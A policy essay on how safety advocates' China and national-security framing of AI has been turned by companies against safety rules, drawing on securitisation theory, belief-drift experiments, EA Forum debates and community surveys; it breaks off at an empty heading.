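Officials in Washington tend to hear the case for AI safety in terms of biological weapons, cyberattacks and the American lead in AI, and few hear it as a choice between a Chinese-led future and an AI that nobody controls. Many safety advocates emphasize national security deliberately, for good practical reasons. But AI companies can use the same premises to argue against safety rules, and advocates may come to believe more of what they say than they did at first.

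### Why advocates argue this way

Samm Sacks of New America told Transformer about an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." Defence and intelligence officials have large budgets, and their job includes preparing for disasters that have never happened. No department is responsible for preventing loss of control of AI. Advocates are therefore more likely to get a meeting if they raise a threat that some official already has a duty to address.

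Security arguments also win votes from both parties, as in the unanimous committee vote for the Chip Security Act. A bill that forced American developers to slow down could not get nearly as much support.

Security law also lets a president act without new legislation. The Commerce Department can restrict chip exports without asking Congress, and Joe Biden used a similar power for AI testing. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026), Biden's 2023 executive order invoked the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make companies share safety test results with the government before releasing their most capable models. Congress had passed no law requiring such tests. But the next president can undo an executive order, as Trump did with Biden's.

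Dario Amodei's testimony to a Senate subcommittee in July 2023 is an early example of a safety advocate arguing in security terms. He classed AI escaping human control as a long-term risk and focused on the medium-term risk that AI would let many more people carry out biological attacks, which he called "a grave threat to U.S. national security". His first recommendation was to secure the AI chip supply chain so that the United States would keep its lead, and his second was to test models.

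Supporters of California's SB 1047, the 2024 bill on safety testing, also looked for allies in the military. *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), a press release from the bill's author, Scott Wiener, cited endorsements from Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, and Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defence. When OpenAI came out against the bill, Wiener's staff pointed reporters to two such experts, according to Digital Insurance's *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation*.

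Advocates can make these arguments sincerely. Amodei does fear AI-made viruses, and an agency that learns to test models for one danger can later test them for others. But officials who have heard mainly about weapons and America's lead in AI have little reason to support a measure that makes sense only if AI itself is the threat.

### Securitisation

Securitisation means presenting an issue as a threat to the nation so that exceptional measures seem justified. The term comes from the political scientists Ole Wæver and Barry Buzan. In their account, an issue becomes a security matter when someone with authority calls it a threat to the survival of something people value and the audience accepts the claim. The government can then act in ways ordinary politics would not allow, such as in secret or without a vote. No issue is inherently a security matter. Air pollution kills far more Americans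 than terrorism does, but Americans mostly treat only terrorism as a security matter.

With AI, the process could run as follows:

1. A safety advocate believes that advanced AI threatens everyone's survival.
2. To reach officials whose job is to protect the United States, the advocate tells them that advanced AI could threaten America.
3. The officials ask who would use it against America, and the obvious answer is China.
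4. They adopt measures that fit that answer. They block China's chips, but they may also hurry American companies along and remove rules that slow them down.

By the third step the threat is no longer AI but China, although nobody has said anything false.

There is some evidence that officials and experts think this way. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a review of academic and policy writing, concluded that talk of an AI cold war comes largely from securitisation, in which officials and pundits see AI as both a military and a civilian technology, and so as the key to national security and to a contest of ideologies. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the Senate's AI hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that speakers tied AI so closely to American democracy and enterprise that criticism became harder. The same industry witnesses described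 AI as both inevitable and so fragile that regulation might stop its progress. Both studies interpret what people said and wrote, so they cannot show that officials would have thought differently if safety advocates had kept quiet.

The language of national security can make supporters of cooperation look disloyal. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI regulation at a Capitol Hill panel with two Chinese scientists. Conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials, Transformer reports. Doug Kelly, who runs the American Edge Project, a Meta-funded advocacy group, said lawmakers who asked for more regulation were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign.

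Some critics hold safety advocates partly responsible for weaker standards. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, accuse AI companies and safety organisations of using an arms race and "speculative 'existential' risks" to justify putting unreliable AI into military systems. They contrast this with the Cold War arms race, during which Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, helped to found the analysis of nuclear risk. Starr thought engineers should measure the risk and the public should decide how much to accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people.

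The comparison shows that a country can compete with a rival and still set strict limits on a dangerous technology. The accusation is too broad, because it groups companies that sell AI to the Pentagon with nonprofits that want those companies to slow down. But Khlaaf and Myers West have a point about the nonprofits that speak of keeping democracies in the lead, because defence contractors use the same phrase to sell their products.

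### The argument turned against safety rules

The fullest history of how companies have used the China argument is "When the Chips Are Down", an unpublished paper from April 2026 by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. Liu summarised its findings in Transformer, which Hashim edits. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also funds the centre where Liu is a resident journalist, and it paid for much of the work at CSET and RAND that the paper criticises. Liu and her co-authors trace several demands, including export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation, to the same story about China. Safety advocates wanted export controls but mostly opposed lighter regulation.

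#### SB 1047

Andreessen Horowitz (2024), the venture capital firm behind the website against SB 1047, also wrote to the bill's author, Wiener. It told him that Chinese companies were "rapidly catching up", which made it "the worst time to be introducing unproven and arbitrary burdens". The firm managed funds with holdings in nearly 100 AI developers. Most of its letter concerned other issues, such as legal liability, the cost to start-ups and the Constitution. The firm also mocked the bill's computing threshold by comparing it to the export controls of the 1990s, whose limits on supercomputers would now cover a smartphone. The same objection applies to the performance thresholds in today's chip controls.

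In its letter to Wiener, OpenAI (2024) agreed that frontier AI might help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but wrote that such risks had national security implications "best managed by the federal government", so California should not regulate them. It added that a federal framework would help America keep its advantage over "countries like China". Safety advocates had spent years persuading people that AI was a national security matter, and OpenAI used that claim to argue against state regulation. Congress had no comparable bill close to passing. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised any of the bill's provisions, and that the bill asked companies only for safety tests they had already promised to do.

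Opponents said the bill would harm the country's competitiveness, Fortune (2024) reported. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it covered only the largest models when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. The China argument was one of several against the bill, and probably not the deciding one. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a weaker law.

#### OpenAI's submission to the White House

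In its March submission on the AI Action Plan, OpenAI (2025) listed American state law among China's strategic advantages. It counted 781 state AI bills that year and argued that state laws were easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones, which gave China an opening for "regulatory arbitrage". This is a reasonable objection to having 50 different sets of rules, but one strict federal law would bind American companies just as much.

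OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership rather than a strict federal law. Companies would give the government access to their models, and Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Asks White House to Shield AI From State Rules* (2025) described the offer as an exchange for relief from state rules. Participating companies would also get protection from liability. OpenAI asked for protection from "state-based regulations that focus on frontier model security", the rules that safety advocates cared about most. The only law it gave as an example was SB 1047, which Newsom had already vetoed.

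The federal partner would help companies reduce national security risks. OpenAI's examples of these risks were cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and Chinese economic espionage, and did not include loss of control.

OpenAI also proposed keeping the three tiers of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule and barring China from "democratic AI systems". It therefore accepted the premise behind the chip controls, and it used that premise to argue against safety laws at home.

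Two months later the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Supporters warned that America would otherwise lose the AI arms race to China, according to Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). The Senate removed the moratorium in July by 99 votes to 1. Abiri calls the thinking behind the moratorium the "Regulation Sacrifice" and says it rests on three assumptions: that a lead lasts, that regulation slows companies down significantly, and that moving faster makes a country safer. He rejects all three on security grounds, arguing that deregulation would leave America more exposed to propaganda, biological weapons and AI that nobody controls. His evidence against the first is that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. If leads vanish that quickly, the leading country would also have little spare time for safety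 work.

#### The super PACs

Companies then used the argument in elections. In August 2025 Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and Andreessen Horowitz launched a super PAC called Leading the Future. Super PACs are American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with a candidate. Leading the Future raised more than $100 million to support candidates with a "pro-AI agenda" and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority", according to Transformer. Meta set up two more super PACs, one of them for California. The American Edge Project ran television and Facebook advertisements about the race with China. Kelly argued that a patchwork of state laws would let China pull ahead.

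#### The postponed order of May 2026

The clearest case involved a very mild rule. Trump had planned to sign an executive order on advanced AI on 21 May 2026, with the heads of AI companies watching. Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed officials and bankers by how well it found weaknesses in software. Under the draft order, the government would have asked companies to voluntarily share their most powerful models between 14 and 90 days before release, so that agencies could look for dangers to banks, utilities and other critical systems.

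Trump cancelled the ceremony hours before it was due to start. He told reporters that America was leading China and that he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead" (Binkley, 2026, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*). The news site Semafor reported that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks had pushed for the delay (Reuters, 2026, *Trump postpones AI executive order, cites need to compete with China*). Their companies did not immediately comment. Trump did not say which parts of the order he disliked.

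Trump signed an executive order within two weeks. It asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess a model before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). Williams (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order*, describes it as a voluntary review of national security risks. The maximum review period fell from 90 days to 30, though nobody has shown that the lobbying was the reason.

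This episode suggests that calling AI a security threat has a different effect from calling it a race. Officials wanted the review because AI could help hackers attack American banks and utilities, and that argument eventually led a president who dislikes regulation to issue an order. The argument about racing China delayed the order. Safety advocates could therefore try to describe AI as a danger to the country without saying that the country is in a race. This would be hard while they are also asking for chip controls, because the usual argument for the controls is that the country is in a race.

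*Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reported that Trump used the China argument again in September, against Amodei's call for a slowdown, and that he and his allies dismissed the safety worries as overblown or self-serving. It was awkward for Amodei to object because he had argued since 2024 that democracies had to stay ahead.

### Whether companies would have used it anyway

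Advocates who speak of China can reply that companies never needed their help to make this argument. Zuckerberg warned senators about Chinese competitors in 2018, before CSET existed and four years before the first big chip controls. By 2019 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, had noticed the "AI arms race" argument and found that its loudest supporters came mostly from technology companies and the defence establishment. Defence contractors had an obvious interest in the argument. Scale AI, which won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022, warned a House subcommittee that China was outspending America on military AI.

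In August 2026, Zuckerberg was still stressing "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", a line Rendall and colleagues quote.

The reply is convincing about the general claim that regulation helps China, but weaker about the more specific claim that AGI is close and that whoever builds it first may dominate permanently. Safety writers did much to develop that idea, which makes every month of delay sound dangerous. An advertising or cloud company would have had trouble inventing it. OpenAI opened its 2025 submission with both AGI and China, describing an industry "approaching" AGI and a Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030".

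Alliances also make the message less clear. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". But less than two months later, Wang co-authored *Superintelligence Strategy*, which opposed an American bid for dominance.

Nobody can know how Congress would have acted if safety advocates had never mentioned China. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote shows that legislators can hear the race argument and still reject companies' requests. Many of the companies that use the race argument against safety rules, such as Meta and Nvidia, also belong to trade groups that oppose strict chip controls, so they did not simply adopt the safety advocates' programme.

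### What the public makes of the race

American voters seem less convinced of the need to race than lobbyists hope. In June 2024 YouGov polled voters for the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that favours caution, and Time magazine reported the results. Three-quarters of Democrats and the same share of Republicans preferred "a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. But the question described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so respondents were choosing between two security arguments, and most chose the one about preventing attacks.

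Gallup asked a more neutral question in 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that Eric Schmidt founded to keep America ahead in technology. About 80 per cent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 per cent preferred faster development with fewer rules. The result is more credible because the sponsor had no obvious reason to want it.

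Polls of people's preferences do not show whether talk of a race changes their minds. Testing that requires giving different messages to people chosen at random. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe came close to such a test in a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans. Some read a nationalist argument about AI competition with China, others read about the dangers of an arms race or about humanity's common interests, and a control group read none of these. All of them then said whether America should invest more in military AI to stay ahead of China, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid an arms race. On average, people weakly agreed with both, and the messages changed their answers only modestly.

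That experiment was about military spending and diplomacy, and it predates ChatGPT. The obvious test would be to describe a safety bill to two groups and warn only one of them that it helps China. Nobody seems to have published such a test. Even a good result would be weak evidence about legislators, who hear the warning from lobbyists and donors as well as in advertisements.

### Arguing oneself into a view

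An advocate may start talking about China as a tactic and end up convinced. This is belief drift, a gradual change of view caused by what people say or whom they work with rather than by new evidence. Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied how people's own statements can change their beliefs.

In the best-known experiment, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith (1959) had male students at Stanford spend an hour on dull tasks, such as turning wooden pegs a quarter-turn at a time. They then paid some of the students $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. Afterwards an interviewer asked all the students how much they had enjoyed the tasks, on a scale from −5 to +5. There were 20 students in each group.

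| Group | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Told no lie | −0.45 |
| Lied for $20 | −0.05 |
| Lied for $1 | +1.35 |

Festinger and Carlsmith attributed the result to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding two thoughts that conflict. A student paid $20 could explain his lie by the money, but a student paid $1 had no good excuse, so he reduced the discomfort by deciding that the tasks had not been so bad. By this reasoning, a poorly paid advocate who freely chooses a tactical argument would be more at risk of coming to believe it than a well-paid lobbyist.

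That part of the theory has not held up well. David Vaidis, Willem Sleegers and colleagues (2024) ran a later version of the experiment in 39 laboratories in 19 countries, with 4,898 participants. Some participants wrote an essay in favour of a policy they opposed, after being told either that it was up to them or that they had to. Dissonance theory predicts that those given a choice will change their minds more, but the researchers found no significant difference. Both groups moved towards the view they had defended, compared with people who wrote about something neutral, so writing the argument seems to matter whether or not the writer felt free to refuse. The researchers could not tell how much of the change came from self-deception and how much from thinking of good arguments.

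In a study by E. Tory Higgins and William Rholes (1978), students read about a man whose traits could sound good or bad, such as a refusal to change his mind. They then described him to someone they believed either liked or disliked him. The students described him more favorably when they thought the listener liked him. Later, their own memories and opinions of the man had shifted in the same direction, and the shift tended to be larger after about two weeks. Students who expected to write a description but never did showed no such shift.

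Researchers have reproduced this effect several times, though apparently never on the scale of the 39-laboratory study. Gerald Echterhoff, Higgins and colleagues found that German students' memories shifted when they wrote for a fellow German, but not when they wrote for a Turkish reader or adapted the message to earn a payment. The effect seems to depend on wanting to share the audience's view of the world. If so, it may pose little risk to an advocate who treats the language of security as a translation, but more to one who wants the respect of colleagues at the Pentagon.

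Competitive debaters are probably the closest that experimenters have come to studying professional advocates. Peter Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and Joël van der Weele (2022) studied international competitions at which organisers assign sides at random. Debaters became more confident in their assigned side, and their beliefs about the relevant facts moved towards it. The effects were smaller than in laboratory studies, but they persisted after an hour of hearing the other side's arguments and when the payment for accurate answers was raised tenfold.

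None of these experiments studied people who work on AI policy. The students who turned pegs had no earlier opinion about the task, and most debaters argue a side for a day. AI policy staff usually hold strong views before they start, which should make their minds harder to change. But they also repeat the same argument for years, to audiences whose approval affects their careers. No AI policy organisation appears to have published what its staff believed before and after they began to argue for chip controls. The experiments are a reason to check whether safety advocates' views have drifted, but they do not show that this has happened.

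## Reasoned agreement or social convergence

Nobody seems to have tracked whether AI safety advocates' views on China changed in the first few years after they began working on policy. Their agreement with the hawks may be reasoned: they weighed the arguments and evidence and reached the same conclusions about chips and the American lead. It may also be social convergence, agreement that comes from shared jobs, funders and audiences, and from penalties for dissent. One person's view can have both causes. Some advocates may never have changed their minds, because they were hawkish to begin with or because they work with hawks without sharing their beliefs.

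### Five explanations and their tests

Each of the five explanations below predicts something that an outsider could observe.

| Explanation | What one should see if it is true |
|---|---|
| Persuasion: evidence changed people's minds | Views change after important new evidence, sometimes away from the hawks. People give much the same reasons to every audience. |
| Adaptation: people in Washington came to think like those around them | Views change after people start working there. Safety advocates elsewhere mostly disagree with them. |
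| Selection: Washington hired people who were already hawkish | People held the views before they got the jobs, and few changed their minds afterwards. |
| Tactics: people joined a coalition without changing their beliefs | People give hawkish reasons to hawks and other reasons to friends. They leave the hawks when their aims differ, for example over binding rules on American companies. |
| Interest: companies gain from limits on their rivals | Positions follow money. Companies with the same interests take the same side, and they drop the argument when it stops being useful. |

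Some of these predictions overlap. A person who sincerely has several reasons tends to mention the one that matters most to the listener, so a change in the reasons someone gives does not prove that they are being tactical.

Adaptation and selection are even harder to tell apart. Suppose one safety advocate in five wants America to beat China. If these people are four times as likely as the others to get policy jobs in Washington, they will hold half of the jobs, although nobody has changed their mind. Now suppose employers ignore people's views, so one hire in five is already hawkish, and three in eight of the others become hawkish after they arrive. Hawkish people will again hold half of the jobs, and a survey of those offices would give the same result. Researchers would have to follow the same people for several years to find the difference.

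### The EA Forum thread of November 2024

The most detailed testimony is in *Ben_West's Quick takes* (West, 2021), a page of short posts that Ben West, who had helped moderate the EA Forum, has kept there since 2021. On 19 November 2024 he wrote that he used to find it a bit silly when effective altruists worried that talking about the power of AI might start an arms race, since he assumed defence leaders would not change policy because of "some random internet charity nerds". The influence of Aschenbrenner's essay convinced him he was wrong. That same week the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI, and the people who replied to West discussed the two together.

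Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, thought this single act had plausibly done enough harm to make effective altruism's overall effect negative. David Mathers asked how anyone knew that Aschenbrenner had influenced the commission, whose report does not name him. In a companion thread, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, another reader pointed out that the background work began before Aschenbrenner was involved. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, still thought effective altruism bore some responsibility, because he doubted that Aschenbrenner would have written the essay without the movement's ideas and mentors.

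Michael Dickens argued that the commission had ignored the movement, since the overwhelming majority of effective altruists in AI safety thought arms races were bad. Habryka was less sure. He had heard that "a substantial chunk" of the policy people around Open Philanthropy had been quite hawkish for years, and that several leaders basically agreed with Aschenbrenner about China. He presented this as a rumour to be taken with a "double-dose of salt", and put the chance that it was true at about 50 per cent. He asked Jason Matheny of RAND, and Luke Muehlhauser and Holden Karnofsky, both associated with Open Philanthropy, to say where they stood. None of them answered in the thread.

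Dickens then went through the commission's list of testimonies and found only one organisation with ties to effective altruism, CSET, which had supplied two of them. He skimmed both and thought neither was clearly for or against an arms race.

#### "Just very costly"

Habryka's impression was that people mostly became hawkish after spending time in Washington working on governance, because there, he wrote, "being pro-China is just very costly". He thought it was especially hard there to argue both that AI would be very powerful and that there was no hurry to beat China to it, so people stopped saying so and adopted the local view. He was not certain of this, and he thought some of the arguments for beating China were not terrible, though most of them assumed that alignment would be fairly easy.

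This is the clearest statement of the adaptation theory by anyone close to the people concerned. But Habryka works in California and was describing an impression, and he did not say who had changed their mind or when. A penalty for dissent also does not show that beliefs changed. Some people may have kept their opinions and stopped expressing them, which would be closer to tactics.

#### The defence of CSET

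A user called Dicentra, who seemed to know CSET's early history well, remembered it very differently. In this account, CSET under Matheny was known for strongly opposing escalation with China. Its researchers did substantial early work to debunk hawkish claims about Chinese AI, showing that it was less advanced than many people in Washington believed. Effective altruists helped because they thought the findings were true and that exaggerated fears were making an arms race more likely.

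Dicentra conceded that some of the same people supported export controls. Habryka replied that the controls were a central example of hawkishness, because everything he had read about them justified them as a way to beat China in AI, though he credited Helen Toner, a CSET researcher and former OpenAI board member, with trying to dispel hawkish views. Dicentra answered that some supporters liked the controls because they set China back without bringing the United States much closer to AGI.

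Habryka and Dicentra were partly arguing about the word "hawkish". Habryka called people hawkish if they supported a policy aimed at China, while Dicentra asked whether they wanted America to race. CSET's record fits Dicentra's description of a group that wanted controls without a race, since Saif Khan asked in his 2021 testimony for both chip controls and cooperation to avoid races to the bottom. The record is weaker evidence of what CSET's staff thought in private, and because Dicentra is pseudonymous, it is impossible to check how close they were to the events.

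#### An older mainstream

A user called AGB gave a third version. In AGB's experience, the argument that "we need to beat China" had been much more popular among effective altruists two to four years earlier, and was the mainstream position just before ChatGPT. AGB's main evidence was an August 2022 post in which Scott Alexander explained why safety advocates were not more hostile to AI companies. Alexander called China the biggest problem with regulation and asked readers whether they would rather OpenAI built superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048.

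West did not remember it that way. He thought this might be because he spent more time with people who were very pessimistic about AI. Many of them had adopted Eliezer Yudkowsky's comparison of the race to monkeys fighting over who gets to eat a poisoned banana first. AGB agreed that Alexander was friendlier to AI than those people were.

If AGB is right, Habryka may have noticed a real difference but misunderstood how it arose. People who went to Washington around 2021 would have arrived with the views then common in the movement. In 2023, after ChatGPT, much of the movement outside Washington became more interested in pausing AI. The policy staff would then have looked unusually hawkish even if none of them had changed their views. One blog post and one person's memory can't establish this, but it is plausible enough that a gap between Washington and the rest of the movement is poor evidence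 that the staff adapted their views to Washington.

### Who held the view, and when

The order of events counts against the idea that several of the most influential people adapted their views to Washington's. Matheny had run the intelligence community's research agency before he started CSET, so he already knew Washington. The best-known essays arguing for an American lead came from Aschenbrenner and Amodei, who made their careers in San Francisco. Habryka had heard from many people that "needing to beat China" was historically one of Anthropic's top justifications for working on more capable AI, and was about 80 per cent confident that this was true. Amodei did credit a RAND draft for his entente strategy, but he could have borrowed the plan from Washington without getting the underlying worry there.

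The timing also makes it harder to explain the agreement as persuasion by evidence. DeepSeek's R1, probably the most striking new evidence of China's abilities, came out in January 2025, after the essays, the first chip rules and years of work at CSET. A LessWrong post, *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI*, collects earlier remarks by people who had dismissed China. Connor Leahy, who campaigns against the development of superintelligence, had said there was "no appreciable risk from non-Western countries". Another forum user had written that China had "neither the resources nor any interest" needed to compete on AGI. The post criticizes the people who made these predictions for not publicly examining their mistakes or reconsidering their strategies.

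Supporters of chip controls also tend to cite opposite facts in their favor. CSET's early researchers thought China was further behind than Washington believed, and some of them wanted controls. When DeepSeek later showed that China was closer than many had thought, supporters took that as a reason to tighten them. Both positions are defensible if the controls' purpose is to limit compute, which China lacks in either case. But if someone would support controls whether China was strong or weak, evidence about its strength can't be their main reason. Their support must rest mainly on the argument that chips are a chokepoint and on a judgement about who should have powerful AI.

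Some people have changed their minds in response to events, though the clearest examples moved away from the hawks. Amodei, for example, went from rejecting a slowdown to asking for one during 2026. Alexander treated China as the main obstacle to regulation in 2022, but argued on Astral Codex Ten in 2025 that ordinary safety rules would barely affect the American lead. His later argument relied on estimates of compute and cost that his earlier one had lacked, as one would expect if evidence had persuaded him.

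Alexander also had reasons for caution about a pause that did not involve China. In an October 2023 post that AGB also quoted, he put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20 per cent. He thought that without AI, there was a better than even chance over the next century that people would be dead or their societies in steep decline. He still thought short, carefully designed pauses could help. Someone with these beliefs might oppose a long pause even without competition from China, so opposing one is not by itself a sign of agreement with hawks.

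### Reasons that change with the audience

In a LessWrong discussion about why a Chinese win would be worse, one commenter reported "flip-flopping". Several times, the commenter had heard a person say their central concern about China was that a Chinese lead made AI more likely to escape control, and had heard the same person say in a different social setting that their central concern was that Chinese values would produce a worse future. The commenter guessed that such people usually had some other reason and picked whichever justification seemed most likely to convince the listener.

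This is first-hand testimony, but it is one person's memory of private conversations, and another participant in the discussion replied that it did not match their own experience. A third participant unintentionally offered an innocent explanation. They supported policies that kept America ahead mostly because a larger lead would let it spend time on safety without China's cooperation, and to a somewhat lesser extent because a future under the Chinese Communist Party would be worse. They were unsure which reason mattered more and said the order might reverse within six months. A friend who asked them at two different times could easily have heard a different "central" concern each time.

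Another participant listed reasons why a safety advocate might want America ahead, and some were about influence rather than values. American advocates have more access to American companies and officials than to Chinese ones, so they have a better chance of persuading whoever leads in AI to pause if the leaders are American and well ahead. The list also included motives that few people would admit to, such as an unexamined wish for one's own country to be stronger, or a feeling that it would be better for one's own country to end the world than for China to do so. National loyalty is not among the five explanations in the table, but it could contribute to any of them, and nobody has tried to measure it.

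The public record shows milder variation than the LessWrong commenter described. Amodei told ChinaTalk that chip controls give safety work more time. Tarun Chhabra left out that argument when he asked the Senate for the controls on Anthropic's behalf. The hawkish case and the safety case are compatible, and a witness has only a few minutes to speak. But if a company regularly leaves out the reason its audience would find strangest, the audience can't tell which policies the company would stop supporting if circumstances changed.

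People who disagree about AI safety also give very similar public reasons for wanting America to win the AI race. *China Derangement Syndrome*, a critical post on LessWrong, collects several of their statements. Alec Stapp of the Institute for Progress wanted America to win so that "free open societies can defend themselves". The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wanted to stop a "much darker Chinese vision" from displacing the American way of life. Sam Altman contrasted an AI whose benefits America and its allies would share with an authoritarian one. The post also lists Amodei's essay. Andreessen opposes most safety regulation and Amodei has asked for mandatory tests, so these statements would not help a listener predict what either wants from Congress.

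### Where safety advocates leave the hawks

Many safety advocates want to restrain American companies and seek an agreement with Beijing, and a person who had fully adopted the hawks' outlook would have little reason to want either.

The Future of Life Institute's ban and Pause AI's treaty would bind American laboratories as well as Chinese ones. Brendan Steinhauser's Alliance for Secure AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation work with hawks every week but have kept aims that hawks do not share, such as domestic safety laws. Anthropic's call for the industry to slow down put it at odds with Trump.

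These positions are more consistent with persuasion and tactics than with adaptation. But they come from people who speak publicly for organisations with their own programmes. Officials, congressional fellows and analysts at think tanks that avoid advocacy have fewer chances to show disagreement, so the absence of public splits among them means very little.

Safety advocates also criticise each other's language. In *Careless talk on US-China AI competition*, a published letter to the Center for AI Safety, an AI safety researcher criticised how the center's newsletter had discussed competition over chips. The researcher generally admired the newsletter but was wary of any message that could encourage a "them-vs-us" mindset, which "destroys humans' ability to think sensibly". The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, later co-wrote a strategy that rejected a race for dominance, though there is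 no evidence that the letter influenced him.

Dissent has also come from people who depend on the same money. Transformer's history of the race story, for example, draws on research that criticises work paid for by Transformer's own main funder. If the funder punished such criticism, one would expect less of it. But publications that exist to criticise have more freedom than policy staff, whose next job may depend on officials and colleagues as well as on a foundation. The researchers most afraid of a penalty would also be the least likely to speak publicly. The threat of a penalty can also come from an AI company and be unrelated to Washington, as with the employee who told Max Tegmark he was afraid to sign the 2025 statement.

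On the forum, effective altruists were openly scornful of the commission that had recommended a Manhattan Project. One commenter said its report contained basic factual errors and incoherent statements, such as a reference to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed. West eventually amended his slogan about a world that listened to the movement. In a description that fits the commission quite well, he suggested that people took whichever of the movement's ideas spread most easily and filtered them through their own preconceptions, until the result only vaguely resembled what a typical effective altruist cared about.

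### What surveys of the safety community show

No published survey appears to have asked a representative sample of AI safety advocates whether they support chip controls, want America to beat China, or have changed their views. The existing polls are small and only indirectly about China.

#### The forum polls

In August 2025 a user named Denkenberger asked EA Forum readers to place themselves on a scale of 21 positions, from speeding up superintelligence everywhere to never building AGI. *Polls on De/Accelerating AI* (Denkenberger, 2025) reports 39 votes. The headcounts below are the published percentages applied to that total.

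| Position | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Never build AGI | 13% | 5 |
| Pause now in some form | 26% | 10 |
| Pause after a particular event or threshold | 21% | 8 |
| Some other regulation | 31% | 12 |
| Neutral | 5% | 2 |
| Speed up AI in a safe American laboratory | 5% | 2 |

Of the 39, 23 wanted a pause now, a pause under some condition or no AGI at all, and only two wanted to speed up AI even in a safe American laboratory. The adaptation theory predicts this for people outside Washington, but so does AGB's theory, since by 2025 the movement would have had more than two years to move away from its earlier view.

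The sample is very weak. Even if the 39 voters had been a random selection of effective altruists, two votes would be consistent with a true share of about 1 to 17 per cent. But they were volunteers, and people who care strongly about a pause had more reason to vote. Denkenberger warned of sample bias and noted that some voters might have averaged several positions into one. The scale also mixed different questions, and none of its positions mentioned China or chips, so someone at almost any point on it could support strict chip controls.

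The same readers were more permissive about individual careers. Of 27 people who voted on what is acceptable, between 67 and 74 per cent thought it was fine to work at an AI company in some capacity, and about half of those accepted work on making AI more capable. Denkenberger noted that this question was about what is permissible, while the other question was about what would be best. But the result may also help explain why people from a movement that mostly dislikes racing work at companies that are taking part in the race.

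On LessWrong, whose regular readers often call themselves rationalists, *Poll on De/Accelerating AI* found that respondents overall preferred a global pause, either now or soon. They also agreed fairly strongly that it was acceptable to pay for AI but not to invest in it, and that safety staff could work even at less careful laboratories. The preference for a global pause doesn't show what they would want if China refused, which is the case that matters most for racing.

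One critic, who no longer identified as an effective altruist because of this issue, thought the EA poll missed the movement's most influential people. The critic believed that the great majority of the movement's money, power and influence was on the side of racing "safely". None of the poll's voters, the critic said, was a large donor or represented Open Philanthropy, the Centre for Effective Altruism or 80,000 Hours. The critic attributed the support for racing to investments in Anthropic or wishful thinking but offered no figures. The point about the sample is sound, because the opinions of 39 forum users are weak evidence of the views of the few dozen people who choose grants and write policy.

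#### The 2026 summit

A survey from February 2026 came closer to covering those people. Its respondents were attendees of an invitation-only summit that the Centre for Effective Altruism ran for leading figures in work on existential risk. Among the 59 who agreed to let the organisers publish their answers, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 per cent.

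Forty-three of the 59 wanted more resources spent on preventing people from using AI to take power, for instance by setting up a permanent authoritarian state. On a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), the average for this risk was +0.78, compared with −0.14 for takeover by a misaligned AI. Attendees who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on preventing misaligned AI takeover too, so the negative average came almost entirely from those who expected AGI later.

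Safety advocates who support chip controls come to support a democratic lead in AI because they fear a lasting AI-powered tyranny. The leaders surveyed widely shared that fear, though not necessarily about China. One respondent thought the authoritarian risks were more likely to come from the national security establishment itself, which no China hawk would see as agreement. US-China relations were among the four areas that attendees most often chose for significantly more money, while technical safety research came tenth out of 14. But attendees could choose US-China relations because they wanted to fund talks, fund competition or understand China better. The survey had no questions about chip controls or racing, and one respondent objected that slowing or pausing AI should have been its own category.

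A critic of the survey suggested that its results might be a product of social convergence. The organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, given them memos in which prominent members of the group argued for more work on AI-enabled takeovers, then polled them and reported what leaders thought. The critic guessed that the invited cluster represented perhaps 30 per cent of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. An organiser replied that the event did select for certain views, but that attendees' own votes had pushed the most popular memos to the top and many people had probably answered the survey before reading any. An outsider can't tell which effect was larger, and the same would be true of a think tank or government office with the same mixture of hiring, reading lists and friendship.

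### What companies gain

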